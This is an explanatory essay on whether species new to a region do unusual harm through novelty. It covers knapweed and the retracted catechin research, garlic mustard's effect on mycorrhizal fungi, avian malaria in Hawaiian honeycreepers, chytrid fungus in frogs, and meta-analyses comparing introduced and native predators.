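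Callaway and Ridenour (2004), in *Novel weapons*, proposed that some invaders release chemicals that strongly inhibit plants or soil microbes that have never encountered them, but do little to the invaders' old neighbours, which have evolved to tolerate them. Such a chemical may have evolved for another purpose, such as helping the roots take up phosphorus or protecting them from microbes, and poison other plants only when people move the species somewhere new. The cane toad's poison is similar, but it harms the animals that eat the toad.

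Many plants release chemicals that can harm other plants, so finding such a chemical in an invader is weak evidence for the novel weapons hypothesis. Its distinctive prediction is that the same chemical, at the same dose, harms plants from the invaded range more than plants from the invader's home range.

Callaway and Ridenour admitted that there was little unambiguous evidence for the novel weapons hypothesis, and that many ecologists distrusted research on allelopathy. Many invaders also spread slowly for years before they become a problem, which is odd if they arrive with an unusually effective weapon. But that delay could have other causes, such as the time an invader needs to adapt to its new home.

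### Knapweed with old and new neighbours

In *Invasive plants versus their new and old neighbors*, Callaway and Aschehoug (2000) tested the idea before it had a name. They collected knapweed and grass seeds in the Caucasus and grew the knapweed with either the Caucasian grasses or related grasses from North America. They added a little activated carbon, a form of charcoal that binds many organic chemicals, to the sand in some pots. If knapweed's roots were poisoning the grasses, the carbon should remove the poison and the grasses should grow better.

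Knapweed suppressed the North American grasses about 70% more than the Caucasian ones. Carbon sharply reduced the harm to the North American grasses but did not help the Caucasian ones. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, with the poison working mainly on plants that are new to it.

The first result could have other explanations. For example, the North American grasses might be weaker competitors that would lose to any vigorous neighbour. Growing both sets of grasses with a second plant that is new to all of them would test this.

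The carbon result seems to answer that objection, because carbon should not help a plant that is merely a weak competitor. However, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Effect of allelopathy on plant performance* that activated carbon can also make more nutrients available. Suppose a grass weighs 10 grams alone and 5 grams beside knapweed, and adding carbon to the soil raises these weights to 13 and 6.5 grams. A researcher who looked only at the pots with knapweed would see the grass grow 30% larger and might conclude that the carbon had removed a poison. But the grass also grew 30% larger without knapweed, and knapweed halved its weight with or without carbon.

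Researchers therefore need to grow each plant alone, with and without carbon. Zhang and colleagues add that carbon might change how strongly plants compete for nutrients, which is harder to check. They recommend combining carbon with other methods.

Extra nutrients alone don't easily explain why carbon helped only the North American grasses, unless those grasses respond more strongly to nutrients. Simple poisoning doesn't explain all the results either, because knapweed greatly reduced phosphorus uptake in the North American grasses but not in the Caucasian grasses, and carbon did not restore it. Callaway and Ridenour suggest that knapweed's roots release substances that free phosphorus from the soil, and that carbon removed these along with the poison. If so, carbon may have deprived the Caucasian grasses of some phosphorus, which could have hidden any benefit they got from the carbon.

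### The case for catechin

Spotted knapweed, a relative of diffuse knapweed, probably reached North America in alfalfa seed from Europe. By 2004 it covered more than seven million acres of the United States. People had released 13 insect species to control it, without success, so a lack of insect enemies was probably not the main reason for its spread.

Ridenour and Callaway (2001), in *The relative importance of allelopathy in interference*, grew spotted knapweed with a native bunchgrass. The grass grew 85% larger when the sand contained activated carbon. Knapweed still outgrew the grass, so even if the carbon worked as intended, poison was only part of knapweed's advantage.

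Harsh Bais and Jorge Vivanco, plant scientists at Colorado State University, then claimed to have found the poison. In 2002 and 2003 they and their colleagues reported that the weed's roots release catechin, a compound that exists in two mirror-image forms. One form was supposed to kill microbes and the other to kill plants. According to The Scientist's *Phytotoxins clear the way*, the 2003 paper in *Science* reported that the second form changed the activity of genes in native plants and killed much of their root systems. It also reported that North American soils contained more than twice as much of this form as soils in the weed's home range, and that European grasses resisted it better than North American grasses of the same genus.

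For a short time, the case for the novel weapons hypothesis looked almost complete. Researchers had a known chemical, an account of how it killed, and evidence that it did more harm to plants that were new to it. *Dual role for an allelochemical*, a 2005 paper by Perry, Vivanco and others, also reported that soil near mature knapweed contained an average of 1.55 milligrams of catechin per gram, an exceptionally high amount.

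### Why the case collapsed

Other researchers could not reproduce these results. In a series of papers that began in 2005, Blair and colleagues found that the earlier extraction methods could not recover catechin from the liquid in which the plants grew, and recovered little from soil. With better methods, they measured up to 100 times less catechin than the earlier papers had reported. They also exposed Idaho fescue, a native grass, to 20 times the concentration that had reportedly killed every plant, and it was only slightly harmed.

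In later tests in Montana soil, catechin slowed the growth of two native grasses only at concentrations far above those expected in the field. Its two mirror-image forms were about equally weak. Catechin is also a strong antioxidant, so it is unlikely to cause the oxidative damage that Bais's team had blamed for killing roots.

In *Concentrations of the allelochemical (±)-catechin in Centaurea maculosa soils* (2007), Perry, Thelen and colleagues, including Callaway and Vivanco, tried to resolve the conflict over how much catechin the soil contained. They found catechin in experimental blanks, samples that should contain none. In 2009 Weir and Vivanco retracted *Intraspecific and Interspecific Interactions Mediated by a Phytotoxin, (-)-Catechin*, a 2003 paper they had written with Bais. They said the blanks pointed to an outside source of catechin in their laboratory, and that they no longer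 had confidence in several key observations.

The 2005 paper on exceptionally high soil concentrations was also retracted, after an investigation found that a third party had fabricated data from the soil samples, according to Retraction Watch's *Sample tampering leads to plant scientist's 7th retraction*.

Retraction Watch's *NSF investigation of high-profile plant retractions ends in two debarments* (2015) describes the end of nearly ten years of investigations. The university had recommended eight retractions or corrections. The National Science Foundation, which had given the researchers millions of dollars, debarred two of them for less than two years each. The foundation's report did not name them, but Retraction Watch matched the notices quoted in the report to papers by Vivanco and Bais.

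### What survived

The experiments by Callaway and Aschehoug, and by Ridenour and Callaway, did not depend on catechin, so the failure of the catechin explanation doesn't affect them. Subject to the doubts about carbon, they remain fair evidence that knapweeds harm their neighbours through more than competition for resources. Only the diffuse knapweed experiment compared the plant's new neighbours with its old ones.

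Vivanco and colleagues had also proposed that diffuse knapweed poisons other plants with 8-hydroxyquinoline. In 2004 they reported that the chemical suppressed North American plants about 30% more than plants from the Caucasus. A second research group later found that diffuse knapweed roots do release it, in amounts that vary with the time of day, but this is not evidence that it suppresses North American plants more.

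Some ecologists still think catechin matters in certain places. When researchers added it to open grassland in Montana, it greatly reduced the growth of prairie smoke, a native wildflower, but the same concentration had no effect on it in soil under nearby Douglas firs. *Catechin-metal interactions as a mechanism for conditional allelopathy* found that some metals made catechin disappear quickly from samples, that calcium preserved it, and that certain combinations of catechin and metals were more toxic than catechin alone. Catechin could therefore harm plants in some soils but not in others.

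This could explain some of the conflicting results, but it also makes the claim harder to test. If a researcher finds no catechin, a defender can reply that the sample came from the wrong soil or the wrong week. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which soils and seasons should have harmful levels of catechin.

Catechin may also affect soil bacteria. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* cites evidence that it slows nitrification, in which bacteria turn ammonium into nitrate, which plants can use. The effect was much greater in soil from the invaded range than from the home range. This fits the hypothesis, although the naive species would be the bacteria rather than the native plants.

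A third knapweed, the yellow starthistle, shows that findings from one species may not hold for its relatives. *No evidence for root-mediated allelopathy in Centaurea solstitialis* (2007) reports that chemicals from starthistle roots harmed a native Californian plant less than chemicals from maize roots did.

### Garlic mustard and the fungi that feed trees

Most plants have mycorrhizal fungi in their roots. The fungi spread through the soil and supply the plant with water and nutrients in exchange for sugars. Garlic mustard, a European herb, grows without these fungi. According to Gross (2006), in *How an Aggressive Weedy Invader Displaces Native Trees*, European settlers planted it in North America in the 1860s as food and medicine, and by 2006 it had reached 30 US states and Canada. Unlike most weeds, it invades shady, undisturbed forest.

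In *Invasive Plant Suppresses the Growth of Native Tree Seedlings*, Stinson, Campbell and colleagues (2006) tested whether garlic mustard harms trees by poisoning the fungi in their roots. They ran five experiments, mostly with seedlings of sugar maple, red maple and white ash.

1. **Invaded and uninvaded soil.** The team collected soil from five forests in Ontario and sterilised half of it. Seedlings in unsterilised soil from invaded ground had almost no fungi in their roots. They grew about as poorly as seedlings in sterilised soil, which suggests that their problem was the loss of living organisms.
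2. **Soil with a known history.** Garlic mustard might have invaded places where the fungi were already scarce. To rule this out, the team grew either garlic mustard or young trees in uninvaded soil for three months, and then replaced them with new seedlings. Fungi colonised 0 to 10% of the seedlings' roots after garlic mustard, compared with 20 to 65% after trees.
3. **An extract instead of a plant.** A single dose of water in which the team had steeped garlic mustard reduced fungal colonisation and seedling growth as much as the living plant did. So competition for nutrients could not be the cause.
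4. **Fungi alone.** The same extract greatly reduced the germination of fungal spores in laboratory dishes.
5. **Other plants.** Among 16 plant species, those that benefited most from the fungi suffered most from garlic mustard. Forest trees suffered more than the weedy herbs of open ground.

Together these experiments are strong evidence that garlic mustard can harm trees through their fungi, at least in pots. The first is the weakest because the team mixed the soil from all five forests before filling the pots, so the ten pots of invaded soil were not ten independent samples of invaded forest.

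The effect may also depend on soil fertility. Poon and Maherali (2015), in *Competitive interactions between a nonmycorrhizal invasive plant, Alliaria petiolata*, note that losing mycorrhizal fungi harms a plant most where nutrients are scarce.

None of the five experiments tested whether the chemicals' novelty mattered. Stinson and colleagues said that they did not know whether garlic mustard's European neighbours resist its chemicals. In 2008, Callaway and colleagues compared the two continents and found that garlic mustard suppressed mycorrhizal fungi much more in North American soils than in European ones. North American plants that depend on the fungi also suffered more than related European plants. This comparison is closer to a proper test of the hypothesis than any of the catechin research. Here the fungi seem to be the naive species, and the trees suffer as a result.

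In an earlier test, in 2004, Prati and Bossdorf measured how garlic mustard affected the germination of two closely related wildflowers, one American and one European. Garlic mustard from North America greatly reduced germination of the American species but not the European one, as the hypothesis predicts. Garlic mustard from Europe reduced germination of both by similar proportions. This second result is puzzling because, if the European species had evolved to tolerate garlic mustard, it should have been less affected than the American one in both cases.

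### Weaker weapons and tougher natives

Callaway and Ridenour expected a novel weapon to become stronger after an invasion, because the most poisonous invaders should take more ground from native plants and leave more offspring. They acknowledged that it could instead become weaker if a small amount of the chemical was enough and making more took a lot of the plant's resources.

The opposite seems to have happened in garlic mustard. In 2009 Lankau and colleagues compared populations of different ages and found that plants from older invasions made less toxin. One likely reason is that once garlic mustard has taken over a patch, it competes mostly with other garlic mustard. A toxin that works on native plants and their fungi brings little benefit there, and a plant that makes less of it can grow more.

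There is also some evidence that native plants become more resistant. *Where Is Garlic Mustard?* (2022), a review of research on the plant, describes another study by Lankau, in which native plants from invaded sites kept more of their fungi in the presence of garlic mustard than those from uninvaded sites.

Natural selection for resistance would produce this difference between sites, but other causes could too. For example, a mother plant that grew under stress may produce different seeds. A common-garden experiment could show whether the difference is inherited, if researchers first raised a generation or two in uninvaded soil. They would also need to give both groups the same fungi, since the fungi may have evolved resistance as well.

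The tolerance of Caucasian grasses may be an older example of the same process. Callaway and Ridenour point out that closely related plants from different continents can differ in their sensitivity to a chemical, while distant relatives from the same region can be equally sensitive. This suggests that tolerance evolved fairly recently, in response to particular neighbours, so North American plants might also be able to evolve it.

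### How much does garlic mustard change a forest?

Results from forests are less consistent than those from pots. *Where Is Garlic Mustard?* concludes that the plant's effects on soil life are among its best studied, but also among the most variable across studies. Some recent work suggests that garlic mustard also changes forests by increasing soil pathogens and altering the microbes that process nitrogen.

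*Negative effects of an allelopathic invader on AM fungal plant species* supports the fungal explanation at a larger scale. It attributes changes in the plant community of a Pennsylvania beech and maple forest to the invader's harm to herbs that rely on mycorrhizal fungi. About 73% of the herb species on the forest floor rely on these fungi.

If garlic mustard and its relatives win by poisoning mycorrhizal fungi, restoring the fungi to the soil should help native plants. It could also help the invaders, because *Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Fungi Boost Development of an Invasive Brassicaceae* (2025) found that the fungi helped an invasive member of the mustard family grow. Removing garlic mustard doesn't solve the problem quickly either, because the mycorrhizal community recovers slowly and some effects last for years.

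### Are invaders poisonous, or is it their novelty that matters?

Researchers have reported allelopathy in 51.4% of 524 invasive plant species, and in 72% of the families those species belong to. The true share of species could be higher, because the count treats untested species as non-allelopathic, or lower, because a single report of an effect at one site was enough to include a species. More importantly, nobody has made a similar count for plants that don't invade. If half of those are allelopathic too, allelopathy doesn't explain why some plants become invasive.

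Zhang and colleagues combined 384 studies in which one plant's chemicals could affect another plant. On average, the chemicals reduced germination or growth by 25%. When all methods were pooled, the effect did not depend on whether either plant was native or introduced. A difference appeared only in studies that used leachates, the liquids produced by soaking plant material. The table shows their average effects, converted to percentages. "Naturalised" plants are introduced species that have established themselves in the wild.

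| Source of the leachate | Plant exposed to it | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Native | 26% |
| Naturalised | Native | 36% |
| Native | Naturalised | 25% |
| Naturalised | Naturalised | 16% |

These averages are very uncertain, and only the second is clearly different from zero. Still, the analysis found that natives suffered more from naturalised plants than from other natives.

Singh and Daehler (2023), in *Meta-analytic evidence that allelopathy may increase the success and impact*, found a similar pattern in 23 studies of grasses. Introduced grasses suppressed native plants by about 24%, compared with 13% for native grasses.

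Both analyses describe their results as support for the novel weapons hypothesis, but neither tests its distinctive prediction, that a chemical harms plants that have never met it more than plants that have. They compare chemicals from introduced plants with chemicals from native ones, so their results might only mean that introduced grasses are more poisonous to everything, including their neighbours at home.

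If novelty itself makes a chemical harmful, the chemicals of native plants should also do unusual harm to introduced plants. They did not in either analysis. Singh and Daehler found weak evidence that native grasses suppress other natives more than they suppress introduced plants. These results count against the hypothesis but don't refute it, because introduced plants that could not tolerate the natives' chemicals may have died out before anybody could study them, and the survivors may have had decades to adapt.

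Zhang and colleagues did find that plants' chemicals harmed distant relatives slightly more than close ones. Distant relatives are more likely to make chemicals unfamiliar to each other, so this is some indirect support for the idea that novelty matters.

The most direct evidence comes from studies that expose plants from an invader's home range to the invader. Zhang and colleagues found only five, including those by Callaway and Aschehoug and by Prati and Bossdorf. They excluded those pairs of species from their analysis because it was unclear which plants to count as native and which as introduced. Hierro and Callaway (2021), in *The ecological importance of allelopathy*, take a more favourable view of the evidence as a whole. They conclude that plants' differing responses to a chemical appear to arise through coevolution, and that this helps some plants to invade. But they acknowledge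 that most studies of allelopathy record that one plant suppresses another without showing how.

A chemical that harms naive plants in a greenhouse may do little in a field. Zhang and colleagues found signs that studies with strong negative effects were more likely to be published. The average effect was not clearly different from zero in experiments that lasted more than 89 days, and only 16 of the 384 studies took place outdoors in natural or partly natural conditions. The average reduction was about 50% in experiments that mixed dead or fresh plant material into the soil. At the amounts of litter that plants drop in nature, the predicted reduction is 3 to 31%.

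## What happens when a host meets a disease new to it?

Once a parasite is in a bird's blood, the bird's survival depends on its internal defences, and it may have very few against a new disease. It has inherited little protection if its ancestors never faced the disease. It also lacks the acquired immunity that animals gain by surviving an infection.

Inherited protection can be resistance or tolerance. A resistant bird limits the infection and carries few parasites or none. A tolerant bird may carry as many parasites as a dying one, but the infection does it less damage, so it keeps eating and recovers. It can still infect the mosquitoes that bite it, which puts other birds at risk.

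Naivety toward a disease differs from failing to recognise a predator, because a host's immune system may detect a new parasite and still respond too slowly or weakly to stop it. Hosts also can't gain immunity by watching others fall ill. Pathogens evolve quickly because many generations pass within one host's lifetime. If a population recovers from a new disease, biologists have to test whether the hosts became hardier or the pathogen became milder.

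### How malaria reached Hawaii's birds

The Hawaiian honeycreepers are a group of more than 50 species and subspecies of small forest birds, all descended from one finch-like ancestor. They evolved without malaria for about six or seven million years, according to *Evolution of Resistance to Avian Malaria Infection in an Endemic Hawaiian Honeycreeper* (Neddermeyer, Cassin‐Sackett and colleagues, 2026).

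Avian malaria needs a mosquito to carry it from bird to bird. *Genetic structure along an elevational gradient in Hawaiian honeycreepers* dates the arrival of the southern house mosquito in Hawaii to 1826. The parasite, *Plasmodium relictum*, probably came later, in birds that people brought to the islands. Neddermeyer and colleagues put its arrival at around 1900, but the date is uncertain because the oldest blood samples from native birds are only from the 1940s (Jarvi, Atkinson and Fleischer, 2001, *Immunogenetics and Resistance to Avian Malaria in Hawaiian Honeycreepers (Drepanidinae)*).

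By the late 1800s, honeycreepers that had once lived down to the coast were very rare below 900 metres, even in forests that looked undisturbed. In 1968 the biologist Richard Warner proposed that introduced diseases were responsible. In 1986 Charles van Riper and colleagues supported this idea with laboratory and field experiments, and explained the pattern by comparing where mosquitoes and birds lived. Malaria spread most intensely between 700 and 1,300 metres, where mosquitoes overlapped with susceptible native birds. Lower down there were more mosquitoes but less malaria, because most of the birds were introduced species that resisted it. The high forests were safe because they were cold, and the parasite develops very slowly inside a mosquito below 21°C.

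If malaria arrived around 1900, it can't explain why the lowlands had already lost most of their honeycreepers. Avian pox, another introduced disease that mosquitoes spread, may have caused some of the earlier losses, and people were also clearing and burning forest. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* notes that nobody observed the first epidemics. It also reports that 16 of the 18 bird losses that biologists have attributed at least partly to disease were in Hawaii, which helps explain why disease was suspected first on Guam.

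### What a single bite does

The best evidence that malaria harms native Hawaiian birds comes from deliberately infecting them. Atkinson, Woods and colleagues (1995), in *Wildlife disease and conservation in Hawaii*, let infected mosquitoes bite young iiwi, a scarlet honeycreeper, either once or several times. The birds ate less, lost weight and became severely anaemic. In those that died, parasites had invaded more than 30% of the red blood cells. Males and lighter birds were more vulnerable.

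Other researchers infected more species with the parasite from Hawaii. *Effects of Malaria on Activity Budgets of Experimentally Infected Juvenile Apapane* (Yorinks and Atkinson, 2000) reports that five of eight apapane, another honeycreeper, died 20 to 32 days after one bite. Neddermeyer and colleagues give the corresponding figure for the Hawaii amakihi, a small greenish honeycreeper, and Jarvi and colleagues list the results for introduced birds.

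| Bird | Origin | How researchers infected it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iiwi | Native | Several bites | 100% |
| Iiwi | Native | One bite | 90% |
| Hawaii amakihi | Native | One bite | 65% |
| Apapane | Native | One bite | 5 of 8 |
| Nutmeg mannikin | Introduced | Bites | 0 of 7 |
| Red-billed leiothrix | Introduced | Injected blood | 0 of 5 |
| Japanese white-eye | Introduced | Injected blood | 0 of 5 |

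Seventeen introduced birds is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be luck. If malaria killed even a third of introduced birds, the chance that all 17 would survive is about 0.1%. Captivity probably weakened the native birds, but it doesn't explain the deaths, because uninfected iiwi in the 1995 experiment survived much better.

This is stronger evidence for naivety than exists for most introduced predators, because the experiments show directly that the infection kills. But mannikins and honeycreepers differ in many other ways, so it would be better to compare birds of one species with different histories of malaria.

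### The amakihi that returned to the lowlands

*Host population persistence in the face of introduced vector-borne diseases* (Woodworth, Atkinson, Lapointe and colleagues, 2005) reports on birds netted in 2002 at nine sites on Mauna Loa, a volcano on Hawaii Island, between the coast and 1,800 metres. The Hawaii amakihi, a native bird, made up between 24.5% and 51.9% of the birds in the lowest forests, where the researchers had expected to find almost no native birds. Amakihi were more common there than in the malaria-free forests high on the mountain.

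Between 55% and 83% of the lowland birds had antibodies to the malaria parasite, so they had not simply avoided the disease, and about 15% of the southern house mosquitoes were infected. The birds were breeding in the lowlands rather than just visiting from higher up, because nearly all the adults were in breeding condition at the peak of the season and many of the birds were young of that year. Their numbers also seemed to be growing. A 1995 survey had found no amakihi at 79 stops along a coastal road, but Woodworth and colleagues counted 62 at the same stops in 2004.

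Most infected lowland birds had few parasites, on average about one infected red cell in a thousand. These low counts aren't good evidence of resistance, because any bird that survives the first weeks of malaria then carries a light, long-lasting infection. A survey of survivors will find low counts whether the birds are resistant or tolerant.

In an experiment published in 2013, Carter Atkinson and colleagues tested for tolerance and resistance by infecting lowland and mountain amakihi in the same way and following both groups through the dangerous first weeks. The two groups developed similar numbers of parasites, but fewer lowland birds died. The lowland birds also lost less weight and kept eating normally. These results show that they had become tolerant rather than resistant. The experiment used wild-caught birds, so it doesn't completely rule out effects of upbringing, but Neddermeyer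 and colleagues note that lowland and mountain amakihi also differ genetically.

The Oahu amakihi, a related species, may instead have become resistant to malaria, meaning that it keeps the parasite from multiplying. Malaria is present on Oahu all year and the birds have no refuge from it, yet every bird survived infection in one unpublished experiment. Neddermeyer and colleagues compared the genomes of 35 wild birds and found 582 genetic variants associated with whether a bird was infected. Some were in genes that control calcium inside cells, and the parasite needs calcium to multiply. Many of the 582 variants may be false positives, because the study included so few birds and used a lenient statistical threshold.

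### The rarest honeycreepers in 2026

Only 17 honeycreeper species remain, and warming is letting mosquitoes into the high forests where most of these species live. The akikiki, a grey and white honeycreeper from Kauai, fell from about 450 birds in 2018 to five in 2023, according to India Today NE's *Millions of mosquitoes released from helicopters in Hawaii to save rare birds*. Observers last saw a wild akikiki on 29 August 2025.

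Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026) describes a study by Hite, Crampton and Paxton that tracked the ʻakikiki's decline between 2015 and 2022. Pairs nested about as successfully as before, but adults died much faster as malaria spread. If the cause had been rats raiding nests, for example, nesting success should have fallen too.

*Probe continues into endangered ‘akikiki deaths* (Maui News, 2026) reported that an unexplained illness killed several akikiki at a breeding centre on Maui in August 2026. In September, 31 remained in captivity. Only a few akekee, another Kauai species, were left in the wild in October. *Native birds suffer dramatic decline on Kauaʻi* (Bender, 2026) reported that the island's anianiau and Kauai amakihi had both fallen from thousands in 2023 to hundreds. The Kauai amakihi's collapse shows how little we can infer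 about a species from its relatives' success on other islands.

Conservationists are trying to remove the mosquitoes by releasing males that carry a strain of the bacterium *Wolbachia*. When these males mate with wild females, the eggs don't hatch. Females mate only once, so a female that mates with a released male leaves no young. Male mosquitoes don't bite. Releases began on Maui in 2023, and the project had released about 10 million males by June 2024. It has received more than $49 million in federal money and $2.4 million from the state, according to *In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan* (Greenaway, 2026).

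Similar releases cut the number of biting females by more than 95% in parts of Fresno, California, according to Reason's *Google Aims to Debug California and Florida by Releasing 64 Million Mosquitoes* (2026). But they targeted a different mosquito, in city neighbourhoods that are far easier to reach than a mountain forest. Three years into the Hawaiian project, Greenaway describes the path forward as "less clear". Hawaiʻi Unites, which campaigns against the releases, complains in *Tell Director of Health Dr. Fink* that the project has published no data showing that they work. The group dates the first releases on Kauai to 2025, too late to do much for the akikiki.

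### A fungus that stops the heart

In December 1996 a biologist returned to a protected forest in Central America and found the frogs dying. Some died in the team's hands, although the habitat was intact and the weather was perfect for frogs. *Witnessing extinction in real time* describes how the bodies eventually helped reveal the cause, a microscopic chytrid fungus called *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*. The same fungus had killed frogs in Australia. By 2009 biologists had found it in more than 387 amphibian species, according to *Silent Springs*.

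The chytrid fungus grows in the outer layers of the skin, which frogs use to take up water and salts. In 2009 Jamie Voyles and colleagues infected green tree frogs to find out how the infection kills them. The skin of sick frogs moved less than half the normal amount of salts. Sodium in their blood fell by about 20% and potassium by about 50%, and then their hearts stopped.

In 2018, Simon O'Hanlon and colleagues traced the fungus to Asia. They compared the genomes of samples from around the world and found that a lineage from the Korean peninsula most resembled the ancestral population. They dated the fungus's global spread to the early twentieth century, when the trade in live amphibians was expanding.

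Naivety could therefore explain why the fungus has devastated frogs in the Americas and Australia but has caused no known collapses in Asia. However, the lineage that caused most of the die-offs was both new to frogs outside Asia and unusually virulent.

### How many species has the fungus destroyed?

In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that the fungus had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which are presumed extinct. They combined published studies, the international Red List of threatened species and expert judgement. By their account, losses peaked in the 1980s and only 12% of the affected species showed signs of recovery.

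Max Lambert and colleagues replied in 2020 that the data and methods behind the figure of 501 species were deficient, and that nobody could yet say how many species the fungus had harmed or which ones. They didn't deny that amphibians were in serious trouble or that disease mattered. Scheele and colleagues stood by their figure and answered that the critics took too narrow a view of what counts as evidence.

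Doubts about such totals predate this exchange. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, a 2011 audit, looked at 421 species that the Red List described as threatened by the fungus. Researchers had both found the fungus and confirmed that it caused disease in only about 63 of them (15%).

That audit doesn't show that the other 358 or so were unaffected. Many frogs disappeared in the 1980s, before scientists knew the fungus existed, so nobody could have tested them for it at the time. Requiring a confirmed diagnosis for every species would almost guarantee an undercount. But without one, researchers must infer the cause from the timing of a decline, the habitat and the fate of similar species, and they may then blame the fungus for losses that had another cause. Ecologists face the same difficulty with the mammals that foxes and cats are supposed to have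 wiped out. The 501 is better treated as an informed estimate than as the minimum Scheele and colleagues present it as. Although the total is disputed, there is little doubt that the fungus has caused mass deaths in many well-studied populations.

### Did the frogs become tougher or the fungus weaker?

Some frog populations have begun to recover in places where the fungus is still present. To find out why, researchers can test whether the fungus has changed by exposing similar frogs to old and new samples of it. They can also test whether the frogs have changed by exposing frogs with different histories to the same fungus.

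In Panama, Voyles and colleagues (2018) compared chytrid fungus from the time of the outbreak with fungus from almost a decade later, and found the later samples just as deadly. They also tested frogs' skin secretions, which can stop the fungus growing. In some species, secretions from after the outbreak worked better than those from before it. Frog populations therefore probably recovered because the frogs had changed. However, chytrid can weaken in laboratory culture, and if the older samples had done so, the comparison could have missed a real decline in the wild fungus's virulence.

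Better secretions also don't prove that the frogs evolved. The fungus may simply have killed the frogs with poor defences, or exposure may have strengthened the defences of individual frogs. As with the black snakes, a common-garden experiment could help show whether they evolved.

In a second case, from California's mountain lakes, Roland Knapp and colleagues reported in 2016 that Sierra Nevada yellow-legged frogs had increased sevenfold in Yosemite National Park over 20 years. In the laboratory, frogs from recovering populations were less susceptible to the fungus than frogs that had no history with it. A weaker fungus can't explain that difference, because the experiment compared frogs rather than strains of the fungus. A weaker fungus may still have helped the frogs recover in the lakes, and the park's decision to stop stocking the lakes with trout, which eat young frogs, also helped.

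Researchers then moved frogs from recovering populations to lakes where the species had died out. *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery* (2024) followed these releases for 15 years and found that the frogs could establish new populations even though the fungus was still there. Its models predict a low risk of extinction for many of these populations over the next 50 years. The frogs limit the infection itself, so they are resistant rather than just tolerant.

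Treating frogs with drugs has worked less well. *Effectiveness of antifungal treatments during chytridiomycosis epizootics* reports trials of an antifungal drug on yellow-legged frogs during or just after die-offs. Among tadpoles and young frogs, the benefit disappeared in less than a year and did not save the population. Treated adults survived better for at least three years. The drug may have given adults time to acquire immunity that younger frogs could not yet develop, or the two groups may have been reinfected at different rates.

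### Why some hosts adapted and others had no time

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a population evolves fast enough to escape extinction. For a new disease, this requires that some individuals can already survive it, and that there are enough of them to breed. Suppose 1% of a species can survive the infection. A population of 50,000 would be left with 500 survivors, but one of 450, the size of the akikiki population in 2018, would be left with four or five, few enough for a storm or bad luck to wipe out.

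Amakihi were more likely than iiwi to survive the disease from the start. About 35% of amakihi survived a single bite from an infected mosquito, compared with 10% of iiwi, and no iiwi survived several bites. In a forest full of infected mosquitoes, so few iiwi may survive that selection has almost nothing to act on.

A disease confined to one host often dies out as that host becomes scarce, but avian malaria can persist in other birds and keep infecting a rare species. Seidl, Parise and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in pathogen load and the pathogen load–infectiousness relationship*, found that many native and introduced birds in Hawaii can infect mosquitoes. They detected the parasite at 63 of 64 sites, according to SciTechDaily's *A Deadly Bird Disease Has Taken Over Hawaiʻi’s Forests*. Chytrid also infects hundreds of species, including some that it rarely kills. These carriers sustain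 the two diseases when more vulnerable hosts become scarce, as lizards and rats sustained Guam's snakes when birds became scarce.

Cold mountain forests kept many honeycreepers alive through the twentieth century, but the birds there stayed naive to the disease. *Stress in paradise* reports that mountain amakihi, which meet few mosquitoes, have not undergone the selection that made lowland birds hardier. Kauai's birds had a similar refuge until mosquitoes reached it. The akikiki then had only a few years to adapt, while the lowland amakihi on Hawaii Island had had most of a century.

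Conservationists could try to speed up adaptation by moving hardy animals, as they did with the yellow-legged frogs, but moving tolerant birds might do harm. *Modeling Future Conservation of Hawaiian Honeycreepers by Mosquito Management and Translocation* simulated the arrival of tolerant amakihi in forests partway up the mountain. At two sites, amakihi became much more numerous and other native birds were no worse off, because malaria was already common. At a third site, where malaria was less common, the number of infectious mosquitoes quadrupled. Amakihi gained nothing there, while apapane declined by 13% and iiwi by 22%.

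## Do introduced predators harm native prey more than native predators do, and is naivety the reason?

Researchers have mostly measured the harm done by introduced predators and the naivety of their prey in separate studies. They rarely run experiments as direct as infecting a bird with malaria to see whether it dies. Studies of harm compare prey numbers with and without the predator, while studies of naivety record how prey react to its smell or sight, usually without letting it attack. A predator could do exceptional harm to prey that recognise it, or little harm to prey that don't, so one kind of study can't replace the other.

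### How much more harm do introduced predators do?

*Alien predators are more dangerous than native predators to prey populations* (Salo, Korpimäki and colleagues, 2007) combined 80 field experiments (45 replicated, 35 unreplicated) in which researchers changed the number of predatory mammals or birds and measured how vertebrate prey responded. On average, introduced predators had twice the effect on prey that native ones did.

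That average depends heavily on Australia, which supplied about half of the data. Introduced predators had a far larger effect on the Australian mainland than anywhere else. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Predation on Animal Prey Abundance*, a review of British vertebrates, gives some support to the same conclusion but calls its evidence inconclusive. Its data came only from game management and the conservation of prey species.

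Salo and colleagues also found the strongest effects on mainlands, which is odd if naivety is the cause, because island animals usually have the least experience of predators. Mongabay's *invasive predators more harmful to biodiversity than native predators* (2007) reports that the researchers suggested Australia is large enough for some prey to have escaped extinction in refuges. On a small island, such prey might have died out long ago, so experiments could not measure the predator's effect on them.

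Paolucci, MacIsaac and Ricciardi (2013), in *Origin matters*, made a broader comparison that included herbivores, invertebrates and life in water. They took 73 effect sizes from 62 studies published in 2010 and 2011. Each was a log response ratio:

R = ln(prey numbers with the consumer ÷ prey numbers without it)

An R of 0 means the consumer made no difference, and an R of −0.69 means it halved the prey. The average R for introduced consumers was 2.4 times the average for native ones, which doesn't mean they removed 2.4 times as many prey, because the scale is logarithmic. If a native consumer leaves 50% of its prey, an effect 2.4 times as large leaves 19%. On continents, the averages were −0.315 for native consumers and −0.895 for introduced ones, or 27% and 59% fewer prey.

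Only three of the studies measured native and introduced consumers in the same place. The rest of the comparison is between different predators in different ecosystems. When Paolucci and colleagues analyzed only the experiments, introduced consumers reduced prey by 64% and native ones by 41%. That difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.103), although leaving out the field surveys also made the sample smaller.

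### Do ecologists only study the worst invaders?

Ecologists are more likely to study an introduced predator if it is doing obvious damage. If researchers tested the most harmful tenth of introduced predators and a random tenth of native ones, the introduced predators would look much more harmful even if the two groups had the same range of effects.

Paolucci and colleagues reply that researchers also choose to study native predators they suspect are important. They searched only recent papers, partly because ecologists had by then become more interested in the benefits of introduced species. These points are reasonable, but we can't tell from them how large the remaining bias is.

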